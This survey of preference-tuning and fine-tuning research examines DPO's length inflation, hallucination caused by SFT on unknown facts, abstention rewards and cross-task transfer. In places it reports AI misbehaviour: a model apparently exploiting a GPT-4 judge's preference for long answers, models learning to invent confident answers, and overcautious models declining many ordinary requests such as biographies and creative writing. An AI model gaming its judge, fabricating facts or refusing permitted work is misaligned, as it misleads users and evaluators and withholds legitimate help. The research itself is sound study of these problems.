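In most preference datasets, readers favour longer answers, but only slightly. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that chosen answers in a set of assistant dialogues from Anthropic averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO on these datasets, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long on average, well beyond the typical length of both the chosen and the rejected ones.

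Some of this growth follows from the formula for preference tuning. Suppose the lengths of the SFT model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each extra token adds a small amount c to the reward. When readers compare pairs of these answers, the chosen ones are about cσ² tokens longer than the rejected ones on average. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(c × length/β) moves its centre up by cσ²/β, so

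growth in average length ≈ (chosen length − rejected length)/β

Chosen answers in the dialogue data average 3.9 tokens, or 5%, longer than rejected ones. The average answer should therefore grow by 39 tokens when β is 0.1 and by 78 tokens, doubling its length, when β is 0.05. These estimates are rough because real lengths don't follow a bell curve and real training only approaches the ideal solution. In the experiments, smaller values of β led to longer answers, as predicted.

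Extrapolation beyond the training data seems to matter too. Park and colleagues calculated the reward implied by their DPO models for different sets of answers. Within the preference dataset, this reward had little or no correlation with length. On the models' own answers, which were mostly longer than those in the dataset, the reward strongly favoured length, which explained 30% to 46% of its variation.

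The answers also grew longer early in training. Within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data, they were almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, had peaked. Further training made the answers longer without raising the win rate. Park and colleagues suspect that the model first learned to exploit GPT-4's bias toward longer answers and then failed to learn subtler qualities.

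### Training that discounts length

The most direct correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token in the answer. In DPO, this gives less weight to pairs in which the chosen answer is longer and more weight to those in which it is shorter. Park and colleagues used a penalty of 0.01 per token in some of their dialogue runs. At that rate, 40 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.40, which almost cancels the reward gap when 60% of readers prefer the longer answer.

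The penalty kept answers much closer in length to the SFT model's and hardly changed the win rate at the same β. Among models with similar average lengths, those trained with the penalty had win rates almost 20% higher on dialogue and almost 15% higher on summaries. So ordinary DPO's improvements did not require such long answers.

A fixed penalty discourages length even when an answer needs it. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) propose a more selective correction. If one answer in a pair has 100 tokens and the other has 150, the first 100 tokens of each count in full. The last 50 tokens of the longer answer get a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 gives ordinary DPO.

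Their explanation of why DPO needs this is less convincing. They calculate the slope of the loss with respect to each answer's probability and find it steeper for the less probable answer, which is usually the longer one. They conclude that DPO mainly promotes the chosen answer when it is long and mainly suppresses the rejected answer when the chosen one is short. But if we use log-probabilities instead, as SFT does, the two slopes are equal in size. A simpler explanation is that DPO's implied reward adds up a term for every token, so a long answer has more terms that can raise or lower its reward.

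The correction worked well, whatever the reason. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an earlier GPT-4 model. The win rates are length-controlled, meaning they estimate how often the judge would prefer the tested model's answer if length gave neither side an advantage.

| Training | Llama 3 8B after SFT: tokens | Win rate | Llama 3 8B Instruct: tokens | Win rate |
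|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning by the team | 167 | 8.4% | 326 | 38.3% |
| DPO | 235 | 12.6% | 393 | 40.2% |
| DPO with a penalty per token | 155 | 12.2% | 318 | 41.1% |
| DPO with a lower weight for extra tokens | 144 | 16.8% | 308 | 44.0% |

For the Instruct model, a weight of 0.5 gave the best results. Ignoring the extra tokens altogether gave worse results, so they must have contained some of what the judge rewarded. DPO can also shorten answers, as it did on another test, where those of Qwen2-7B-Instruct went from 359 tokens to 321.

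Preference tuning can also make a model more concise if the comparisons favour short answers. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled two solutions to each mathematics problem from small reasoning models and always labelled the shorter one as preferred, whether or not it was correct. Training on these pairs cut the average length by about 30% to 60%, while accuracy fluctuated but didn't fall much. Most of the reduction came from wrong solutions, which were much longer before training. Correct solutions became 10% to 25% shorter.

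This labelling rule would be a bad choice for most tasks, because an empty answer would always rank first. It worked here because these models' shorter solutions were often good enough. When Su and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each problem, the shortest was correct for more than 60% of problems with every model and dataset they tried. Accuracy usually rose with length at first and then fell.

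### One question before and after preference tuning

*Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert's appendix to the RLHF textbook, prints two answers from Tülu 3 70B to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The model gave the first answer after SFT and the second after a form of DPO that controls for length.

The SFT model wrote about 290 words in four plain paragraphs that defined the term, contrasted it with ordinary reinforcement learning, described its advantages and mentioned some difficulties and uses. After DPO, the model wrote about 550 words. This answer began with two similar paragraphs, followed by a numbered list of five aspects of the method, a list of applications, a list of four challenges and a closing paragraph. Many list items had bold labels.

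Lambert considers the information in the two answers similar, but the longer answer is clearly better on one point. It explains that people compare pairs of outputs and that training infers a reward function from their choices, which is the core of RLHF as developers use it for language models. The SFT answer only mentions preferences in a list of possible kinds of feedback. Some readers would find the extra structure useful and others tiring, so we can't tell from a single pair of answers whether the training made the model better overall, but the pair does show that answers can still grow a lot under a method that controls for length.

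### Benchmarks that correct for length

When the judge of a chat benchmark favours long answers, developers can raise a model's score by making it wordier. Lambert describes a period around 2023 and 2024 when papers reported that small models had beaten GPT-4 on such benchmarks, although few people adopted those models. The makers of the AlpacaEval and WildBench benchmarks responded by adding corrections for length. Park and colleagues note that the best open models of the time matched strong commercial ones on AlpacaEval's raw win rates but lagged well behind on length-corrected scores.

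These corrections remove an easy way to inflate scores, but they don't separate padding from useful detail. If better answers tend to be longer because they cover more, correcting for length also removes some of the credit for covering more. A low length-controlled score for a wordy model therefore doesn't prove that its extra words are worthless.

Answers don't have to be long to be popular, either. Lambert says that Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models were more succinct than their contemporaries and still scored extremely high on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. Olmo 3's developers had versions with higher chat ratings from language-model judges, but chose a final version that scored better in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

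### Whether raters still favour long answers

Recent data suggests that people still favour longer answers, though the size of the effect varies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons by human annotators, many of them specialists. Preferred answers were 8.7% longer than the others on general prompts, 10.6% longer on science and mathematics, and 19.4% longer on code, but only 3.6% longer in languages other than English. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also finds a consistent but modest bias towards longer answers, and reports that length alone poorly predicts which answer people chose.

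The bias seems to depend partly on whether people read or hear an answer. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 53 people rated written answers and another 53 rated the same kind of material as audio. Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was about 40% larger for text. This may be because readers can skim the parts they don't need and listeners can't.

Model judges often favour longer answers more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, looked at pairs of answers that human annotators had rated as ties. When a judge picked a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, with rates ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured length slightly less than people did. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which compared answers to the same medical question, answers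 twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher with a judge, and about 3 places higher in some longer conversations.

A preference for length could do harm in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that in comparisons of clinical advice, the winning answers were systematically longer, even when they weren't better on the criteria that matter for safety.

The HelpSteer3 data also shows how much these differences can matter in training. The team trained one reward model on the English comparisons and another on the multilingual ones, then used each to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They also tried an older reward model. The table gives the average length of answers on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, and the score from a model judge.

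| Reward model | Characters per answer | Change in length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3,020 | – | 62.4 |
| English | 10,203 | +238% | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 2,946 | −2.5% | 69.8 |
| Older | 3,558 | +18% | 80.7 |

Annotators had preferred English answers that were roughly 10 to 20% longer, and training amplified this preference, making answers more than three times as long. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based notation, the trained model also explained the notation, listed software for playing the tune and gave tips on composing. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that beginners might welcome the extra material, and that future models should adapt to what each user already knows.

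The older reward model achieved about three quarters of the improvement in score with only 18% more text, so most of the gain didn't require very long answers. The remaining quarter might be due to better answers or to the judge favoring longer ones, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

### Separating length from quality

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents, such as summaries, client emails and draft arguments, at three intended levels of quality. They then asked practising lawyers to compare them. The lawyers chose the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time, but that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons.

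The team then kept the best documents and had the model rewrite the weaker ones so that they were longer. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these new pairs. On the original versions of the same pairs, they had preferred the better document 70.3% of the time, and now they preferred it only 43.7% of the time. Suppose that length adds L percentage points to the better document's win rate when that document is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter, while everything else adds Q:

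50 + Q + L = 70.3
50 + Q − L = 43.7

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the better document's original advantage. The 95% interval for the share not associated with length is wide, from 5.8% to 56.5%.

Yang and colleagues caution that this still doesn't isolate a bias toward length. A model told to write a longer document may add useful analysis, and the lawyers may have been right to reward it. In the original comparisons, how much longer one document was than the other hardly mattered, which suggests that the lawyers weren't judging by length alone.

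A cleaner experiment would fix the content before varying the length. For each prompt, researchers could prepare one correct and one flawed set of claims, then write a concise and a verbose version of each. Independent experts would check that the verbose versions add no information. Readers would compare all four answers in random order. Their choices between versions of the same claims would measure the effect of length, and their choices between correct and flawed answers of equal length would measure the effect of quality.

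Wang, Zeng and colleagues gave their reward models a similar test, using an existing benchmark in which wrong answers may differ from right ones by a single word. When both answers were concise, the English reward model preferred the right one 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was verbose, this fell to 59.8%. The multilingual reward model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Running the same comparisons with people would show how much of this weakness came from the annotators and how much from training the reward model.

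Length can also be part of quality, so the experiment would need another condition in which the verbose answers add true and relevant information. Asking people which answer they prefer wouldn't be enough, because an answer can look thorough without being useful. Researchers could let each person read one answer, then test what they learned and record how long it took. If readers of the longer answers did better on the test, a preference for length would be at least partly justified. If they took longer but did no better, developers would have good reason to remove that preference from the training data.

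## Demonstrations containing facts the model does not know

Reading a demonstration doesn't reveal whether the model already knows the facts in it. In a talk in April 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that, for this reason, SFT can teach a model to make things up. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, retells the argument and concludes that truthful answers require reward training.

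### How a true answer can teach guessing

Schulman describes a pretrained model as a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model how to use them. The Decoder reports two examples from his talk. In the first, a demonstration gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction, and a model that already has this fact learns to state facts it has stored. In the second, a demonstration correctly names *Solo* as the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the pretraining data never mentioned the film, the model has no fact to retrieve, and training on the demonstration makes it more likely to produce a title anyway.

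The model might memorise this title, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful, since developers want SFT to improve answers to other questions. If what it learns generalises, the model has learned to answer whether or not it knows the fact. The argument applies only to questions a model must answer from memory, not to tasks such as summarising a supplied document or writing a story.

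Adding demonstrations of "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem if the labelers writing them can't tell what the model knows. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Labelers know 90 of the answers, independently of which ones the model knows, and write "I don't know" for the other 10. If the questions give no clue to which ones the labelers could answer, the model fits the demonstrations best by answering each question 90% of the time. It then guesses on 36 of the 40 questions it can't answer and declines 6 of the 60 it can. Schulman thought demonstrations can teach a model how to express uncertainty, but not when to express it.

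Leo Gao had described the same problem in 2021, in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*. Write h for something the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't. A model that imitates the demonstrator perfectly produces the text x with probability

p(x) = Σ p(x | h) p(h)

where the sum runs over every value of h that the model considers possible. Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to picking a value of h at random, according to how likely the model considers it, and then writing as if that value were certain.

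Training on a stronger model's answers makes this problem worse, because the teacher knows many facts that the student doesn't. The student learns to make up answers to questions that only the teacher could answer, and may also learn to decline questions that it could answer but the teacher couldn't. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more, that is, state more plausible falsehoods. Later that year, Gudibande and colleagues found that such models' scores dropped on the Natural Questions benchmark, which weakly supports his prediction.

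Readers of Goldberg's post objected that SFT changes the model's weights, so it might add the missing fact, as pretraining does. Testing this requires an experiment. One reader also pointed out that InstructGPT's SFT models made things up less often than its RLHF models. But that evaluation counted invented details in tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains the facts, so it is weak evidence about answers from memory.

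### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran their main test on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, using short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question.

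| Category | How often the model was right | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer always right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only random samples sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

The team then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown facts made almost no difference to models stopped at that point, but a large difference to models trained for 50 passes.

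A simple formula described test accuracy throughout training:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the same share for Unknown facts. If half the dataset is Unknown, learning all the Unknown facts should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training. When every training fact was Unknown, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on types of question that weren't in the training data, which Gekhman and colleagues attribute to a general habit of answering without knowledge.

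### Guessing or forgetting

A model that gets a familiar question wrong may have learned to guess, or it may have lost the fact. The 2024 experiment measured only accuracy, so it couldn't distinguish the two. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, began by reproducing the effect with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. When they trained on 8,000 well-known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on other well-known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

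They then taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model knows nothing about any of these places, so a habit of guessing should develop in either case. But a million facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while identifiers never lowered it by more than 4, even with a million facts. Names that mixed real pieces with random ones lowered it by an amount in between.

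Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Let k be the internal representation of a place and u the output direction for a country. Learning that a new place is in country a changes the score of country y for an old place by

step size × [u(y) · (u(a) − ū)] × [k(new) · k(old)]

where ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two places' representations overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan, whereas an identifier hardly overlaps with Milan at all.

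The experiment is good evidence that most of the lost accuracy is due to forgetting. It doesn't refute Schulman's argument, which concerns questions the model can't answer, because it tested only facts the model had known well. A habit of guessing about random identifiers also might not carry over to real cities.

Most of the forgetting could be avoided while still using SFT on the same demonstrations. Adding a penalty for departing from the probabilities of an earlier snapshot of the model reduced forgetting from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also prevented most of the forgetting, but the model then learned only 1% of the new facts.

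### News events and two-step questions

Raghavendra and colleagues, whose scaling results supported the view that SFT teaches skills, also report success in teaching new facts, which may seem surprising given the damage described above. They collected 100 news events from after the pretraining cutoff of Llama-3-8B. For each, they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is.

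They compared the base model with a copy fine-tuned on 2,700 older questions to recall the relevant event and then reason from it. They gave both models the events either through SFT on the direct questions or in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Base model: direct | Base model: two-step | Reasoning copy: direct | Reasoning copy: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the events | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
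| After SFT on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The direct scores after SFT mostly measure memorisation, since the models trained on those questions. The two-step scores show that SFT can add usable facts that pretraining could not have supplied. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model absorb such facts, but the table supports this only weakly. SFT on the events raised the base model's two-step score by 25 points and the reasoning copy's by 28, so most of the copy's lead existed before that SFT. Reasoning training helped more when the event was in the prompt, raising the score by 44 points rather than 22.

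These results are compatible with the findings of Gekhman and colleagues, whose model also learned the Unknown facts eventually but forgot some older ones. Raghavendra and colleagues taught only 100 facts and didn't test whether their models had forgotten others. Invented events also remained a major source of their models' errors, though less so for the reasoning copy.

### Writing demonstrations to match the model

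Developers can test what a model knows before they write its demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were Unknown and replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Compared with training on the original answers, the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 43% to 36%, while the share answered wrongly fell from 57% to 22%. Further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

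The model can't have memorised which test questions to decline, so it must have learned some signal that it doesn't know an answer. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) proposes that a model falls back on a default answer as questions become less familiar. If the unfamiliar questions in the training data are all answered "I don't know", that becomes the default.

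Long answers are harder to match to what a model knows, because one answer can mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split 3,468 demonstrations into separate claims and had a stronger model write five questions about each factual claim. They kept a claim if the base model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. The stronger model then rewrote each demonstration without the rejected claims, or turned it into a refusal if too little was left.

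They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the result and asked for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56% of the model's claims, up from 36% after ordinary SFT. But the model declined 252 requests, up from 4. Supported claims halved to about 2,600, while unsupported ones fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. Some refusals were plainly unnecessary. On an instruction-following test, the model declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

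Training on the base model's own answers is simpler, but it did not help. Those answers contain the model's errors, so they don't reliably show what it knows.

Becker and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence for Schulman's argument. They built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but varied the factual claims in the other answers. After training, the model declined 214 of the 500 biographies when it had known all of these claims, 13 when it had known half, and 4 when it had known none. The refusals matched the limits of the model's knowledge only in the first set, because the other two also included answers with claims it did not know. The size of the effect is uncertain because the answers with no known claims were also somewhat shorter, and the team ran this comparison on only one model.

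### Scoring "I don't know"

Rewards can also teach a model to guess. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that confident guessing persists because developers optimise models for tests graded this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

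"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. The table shows this expected score.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 50% (penalty 1) | Threshold 90% (penalty 9) |
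|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to pretraining rather than SFT. They show that even error-free pretraining data should lead a model to make false statements about facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Demonstrations that match the model's knowledge would avoid encouraging this tendency, but the base model would still have it.

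In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models by scoring a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training compares several answers to the same question, so "I don't know" becomes more likely when the other answers are wrong and less likely when enough of them are right. The table shows average results, as percentages, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of factual questions.

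| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| SFT, with "I don't know" where 256 attempts all failed | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Rewards for right answers only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Rewards with "I don't know" scored in between | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Rewarding only right answers eliminated "I don't know" responses as completely as ordinary SFT did. The two models trained to decline did so about equally often, but the one trained with rewards was right on 60% of the questions it answered, compared with 37% for the one trained with SFT. Rewards therefore seem better than SFT at teaching a model which questions to decline, although some of the gap may arise because SFT on correct answers lowered accuracy by itself.

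Goldberg had suggested scores of this kind in 2023 and warned that they would be hard to get right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for abstaining controls the balance between accuracy and hallucination. In *KARL* (2026), Gao, Huang and colleagues found that fixed scores can make a model far too cautious. Early in training, the model's attempts at many questions are all either wrong or "I don't know", so training keeps favouring "I don't know" before the model gets better at answering. After training with scores of 1, 0 and −1, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 83% of the questions in Natural Questions.

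The alternative method rewards "I don't know" only when none of the model's sampled answers to that question is right, and penalises it otherwise. It first rewards only right answers, on part of the data, so that the model improves before it learns to decline. On the same test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong with this method, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% with fixed scores. The new method scores higher if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, but fixed scores do better if a wrong answer loses nine times as many.

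### Whether the limit belongs to SFT

SFT taught models to decline unfamiliar questions once researchers had checked what the models knew, and reward training taught them to guess when "I don't know" scored no better than a wrong answer. Goldberg's conclusion that truthfulness requires reward training is therefore too strong, and most of the problem lies in demonstrations that don't match what the model knows.

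With SFT, someone has to test what the model knows before writing its demonstrations, and the results become outdated as training changes what the model can recall. Reward training samples the current model's answers anyway, so it can keep adjusting which questions the model declines. But it can't reinforce "I don't know" in a model that never says it, so Goldberg suggests teaching that response with a few demonstrations first.

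## Whether fine-tuned skills carry over to new tasks

A model fine-tuned on worked algebra might learn habits, such as checking each step, that also help it write code, or it might only get better at algebra. Many researchers now expect the narrow result from SFT and the broad one from reward training. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two tasks after changing the rules used in training, and its title became a slogan for this view.

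### Changing the rules after training

In the first task, the model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that combines their values to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contained at least one of them. The prompt included the rule both times. In the second task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It learned to describe its turns by compass direction, such as "northeast", but had to use relative directions, such as "slightly left", in the test.

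Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that also accepts images, with SFT. They then continued with either more SFT or reward training, using equal amounts of computation. The table shows the percentage of card hands solved, or of individual moves chosen correctly, under the new rules.

| Task | After first SFT | After more SFT | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
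| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

More SFT made the model worse in all four cases, and reward training made it better. The same happened when the pictures changed but the rules did not. For models trained on black suits and tested on red ones, reward training raised the success rate from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

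Every card prompt in training stated the same rule, so a model could have fitted the demonstrations perfectly by ignoring the rule and always counting a king as 10. But reward training used only one rule too, so this ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Each demonstration also gave a single correct answer, whereas in reward training the model could try again after a program rejected its answer. With ten attempts per hand, reward training improved the score under the new rule by 5.99 points, compared with only 0.48 points with one attempt. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on card games that included mistakes and the program's replies, but the score under the new rule still fell.

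The slogan overstates how well reward training generalizes, since the model still failed on about 85% of the card hands under the new rule. Reward training also depended on SFT. When the team skipped the first round of SFT on the card game, every run failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program couldn't extract an equation to score. DeepSeek's R1-Zero succeeded without SFT, but it had a different base model. After too much SFT had reduced a navigation model's accuracy under the new rules to below 1%, reward training could not restore it.

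### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, studied a more practical kind of transfer. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, using either SFT or reward training, and tested it on other subjects. For SFT, they used solutions with long reasoning written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. The table gives scores in percent.

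| Test | Base model | SFT | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented content (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods brought similar gains in mathematics, science and planning, so SFT did transfer to some extent. But SFT also made the model worse at coding and following instructions. When a user asked for a resignation email, the SFT model deliberated as if it were solving a problem, with many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", because its reasoning habit had carried over to a task where it didn't help.

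The HaluEval result is probably weak evidence about the model's judgement. The questions have "Yes" or "No" answers, so guessing should score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% is almost certainly failing to answer in a form the grader accepts.

Huan and colleagues also evaluated more than 20 published models and found that those trained with rewards usually transferred better. However, the reward-trained models they list all started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned ones, which had more instruction-following ability to lose. In one exception to the pattern, LIMO and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reward-trained model of the same size, had nearly identical, slightly negative scores on the team's index of transfer to tasks that need little reasoning.

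### Training for longer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some of these failures come from stopping training too early. They fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 20,480 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B again wrote the solutions, with long chains of thought, and a program verified the final answers. They made eight passes through the data instead of one or two. The table shows scores in percent, averaged over three runs.

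| Passes through the data | AIME 2024 | Coding | Science | Instructions | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 4 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

After one pass, the model was much better at mathematics, slightly better at coding and science, and worse at following instructions. A researcher who stopped there would conclude, much as Huan and colleagues did, that SFT transfers poorly. With more training, every score in the table rose above the base model's. Instruction following was the last to do so, between the second and fourth passes.

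Answer length helps explain the dip in scores. Early in training, the model's science answers grew from about 1,000 tokens to more than 23,000, then gradually shortened as its scores recovered. The tests cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, so many answers at the low point were probably unfinished. By then the model had learned to keep reasoning, but not yet how to make progress or when to stop. In one geometry problem, halfway through the first pass over the training data, it derived an unmanageable equation, wrote repeatedly that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. After eight passes, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, but found and corrected the error by solving the problem a second way.

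Ren and colleagues found that eight passes through about 2,500 problems gave better results than one pass through all 20,480, using the same number and size of training steps. Scores were higher in mathematics (61.7% against 48.0%), coding (51.7% against 45.4%) and science (59.9% against 46.8%). If SFT only memorised its examples, repeating them should have hurt transfer. Transfer did eventually suffer when the model was trained for sixteen passes at twice the usual learning rate, with no reduction in that rate over time. The coding score peaked at 51.3% and then fell to 30.9%, below the base model's. The mathematics scores also fell, and answers started getting longer again.

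Stopping training early doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies. Huan and colleagues' model was still worse than the base model at coding after roughly 70,000 examples, counting repeats, whereas Ren and colleagues' model had already overtaken the base model after 20,480 examples. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 60.4% on MATH500 in one study and 77.8% in the other, so the teams must have run the tests differently. On HaluEval, Huan and colleagues' score fell to 2.3%, while Ren and colleagues' rose from 54.7% to 76.0% after a single pass through the training data. Some of the harm that Huan and colleagues attributed to SFT may therefore come from how they collected or graded the answers.

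### Which demonstrations transfer

Ren and colleagues then changed the demonstrations and kept the base model and training schedule the same. The table shows scores in percent after eight passes. The scores come from single runs, so those for mathematics with long reasoning differ slightly from the averages above.

| Demonstrations | AIME 2024 | Coding | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
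| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions, reasoning removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| The same problems, uneven human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Coding with long reasoning | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

The arithmetic game is Countdown, in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides a few given numbers to reach a target. Solving it takes trial and error, and the teacher's reasoning included failed attempts, changes of plan and checks. That reasoning taught no geometry, probability or programming, yet the AIME score almost tripled, and the coding and science scores rose by roughly 6 and 11 points. The model must have carried over mainly a way of searching for an answer. The mathematical knowledge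 had to come from the base model, so the result also supports the elicitation view.

Countdown closely resembles Chu and colleagues' card game, but SFT had nearly opposite effects in the two studies. The demonstrations could plausibly explain the difference, since Chu and colleagues trained the model to give the equation without a long search for it. This explanation is untested, because Ren and colleagues tested whether Countdown's methods helped with other subjects and never changed the game's rules after training.

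Training on coding demonstrations improved performance in mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics demonstrations did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only memorise during SFT. Some of what the models learned was still specific to the subject, since those trained on coding demonstrations scored almost 12 points higher on coding than those trained on mathematics demonstrations.

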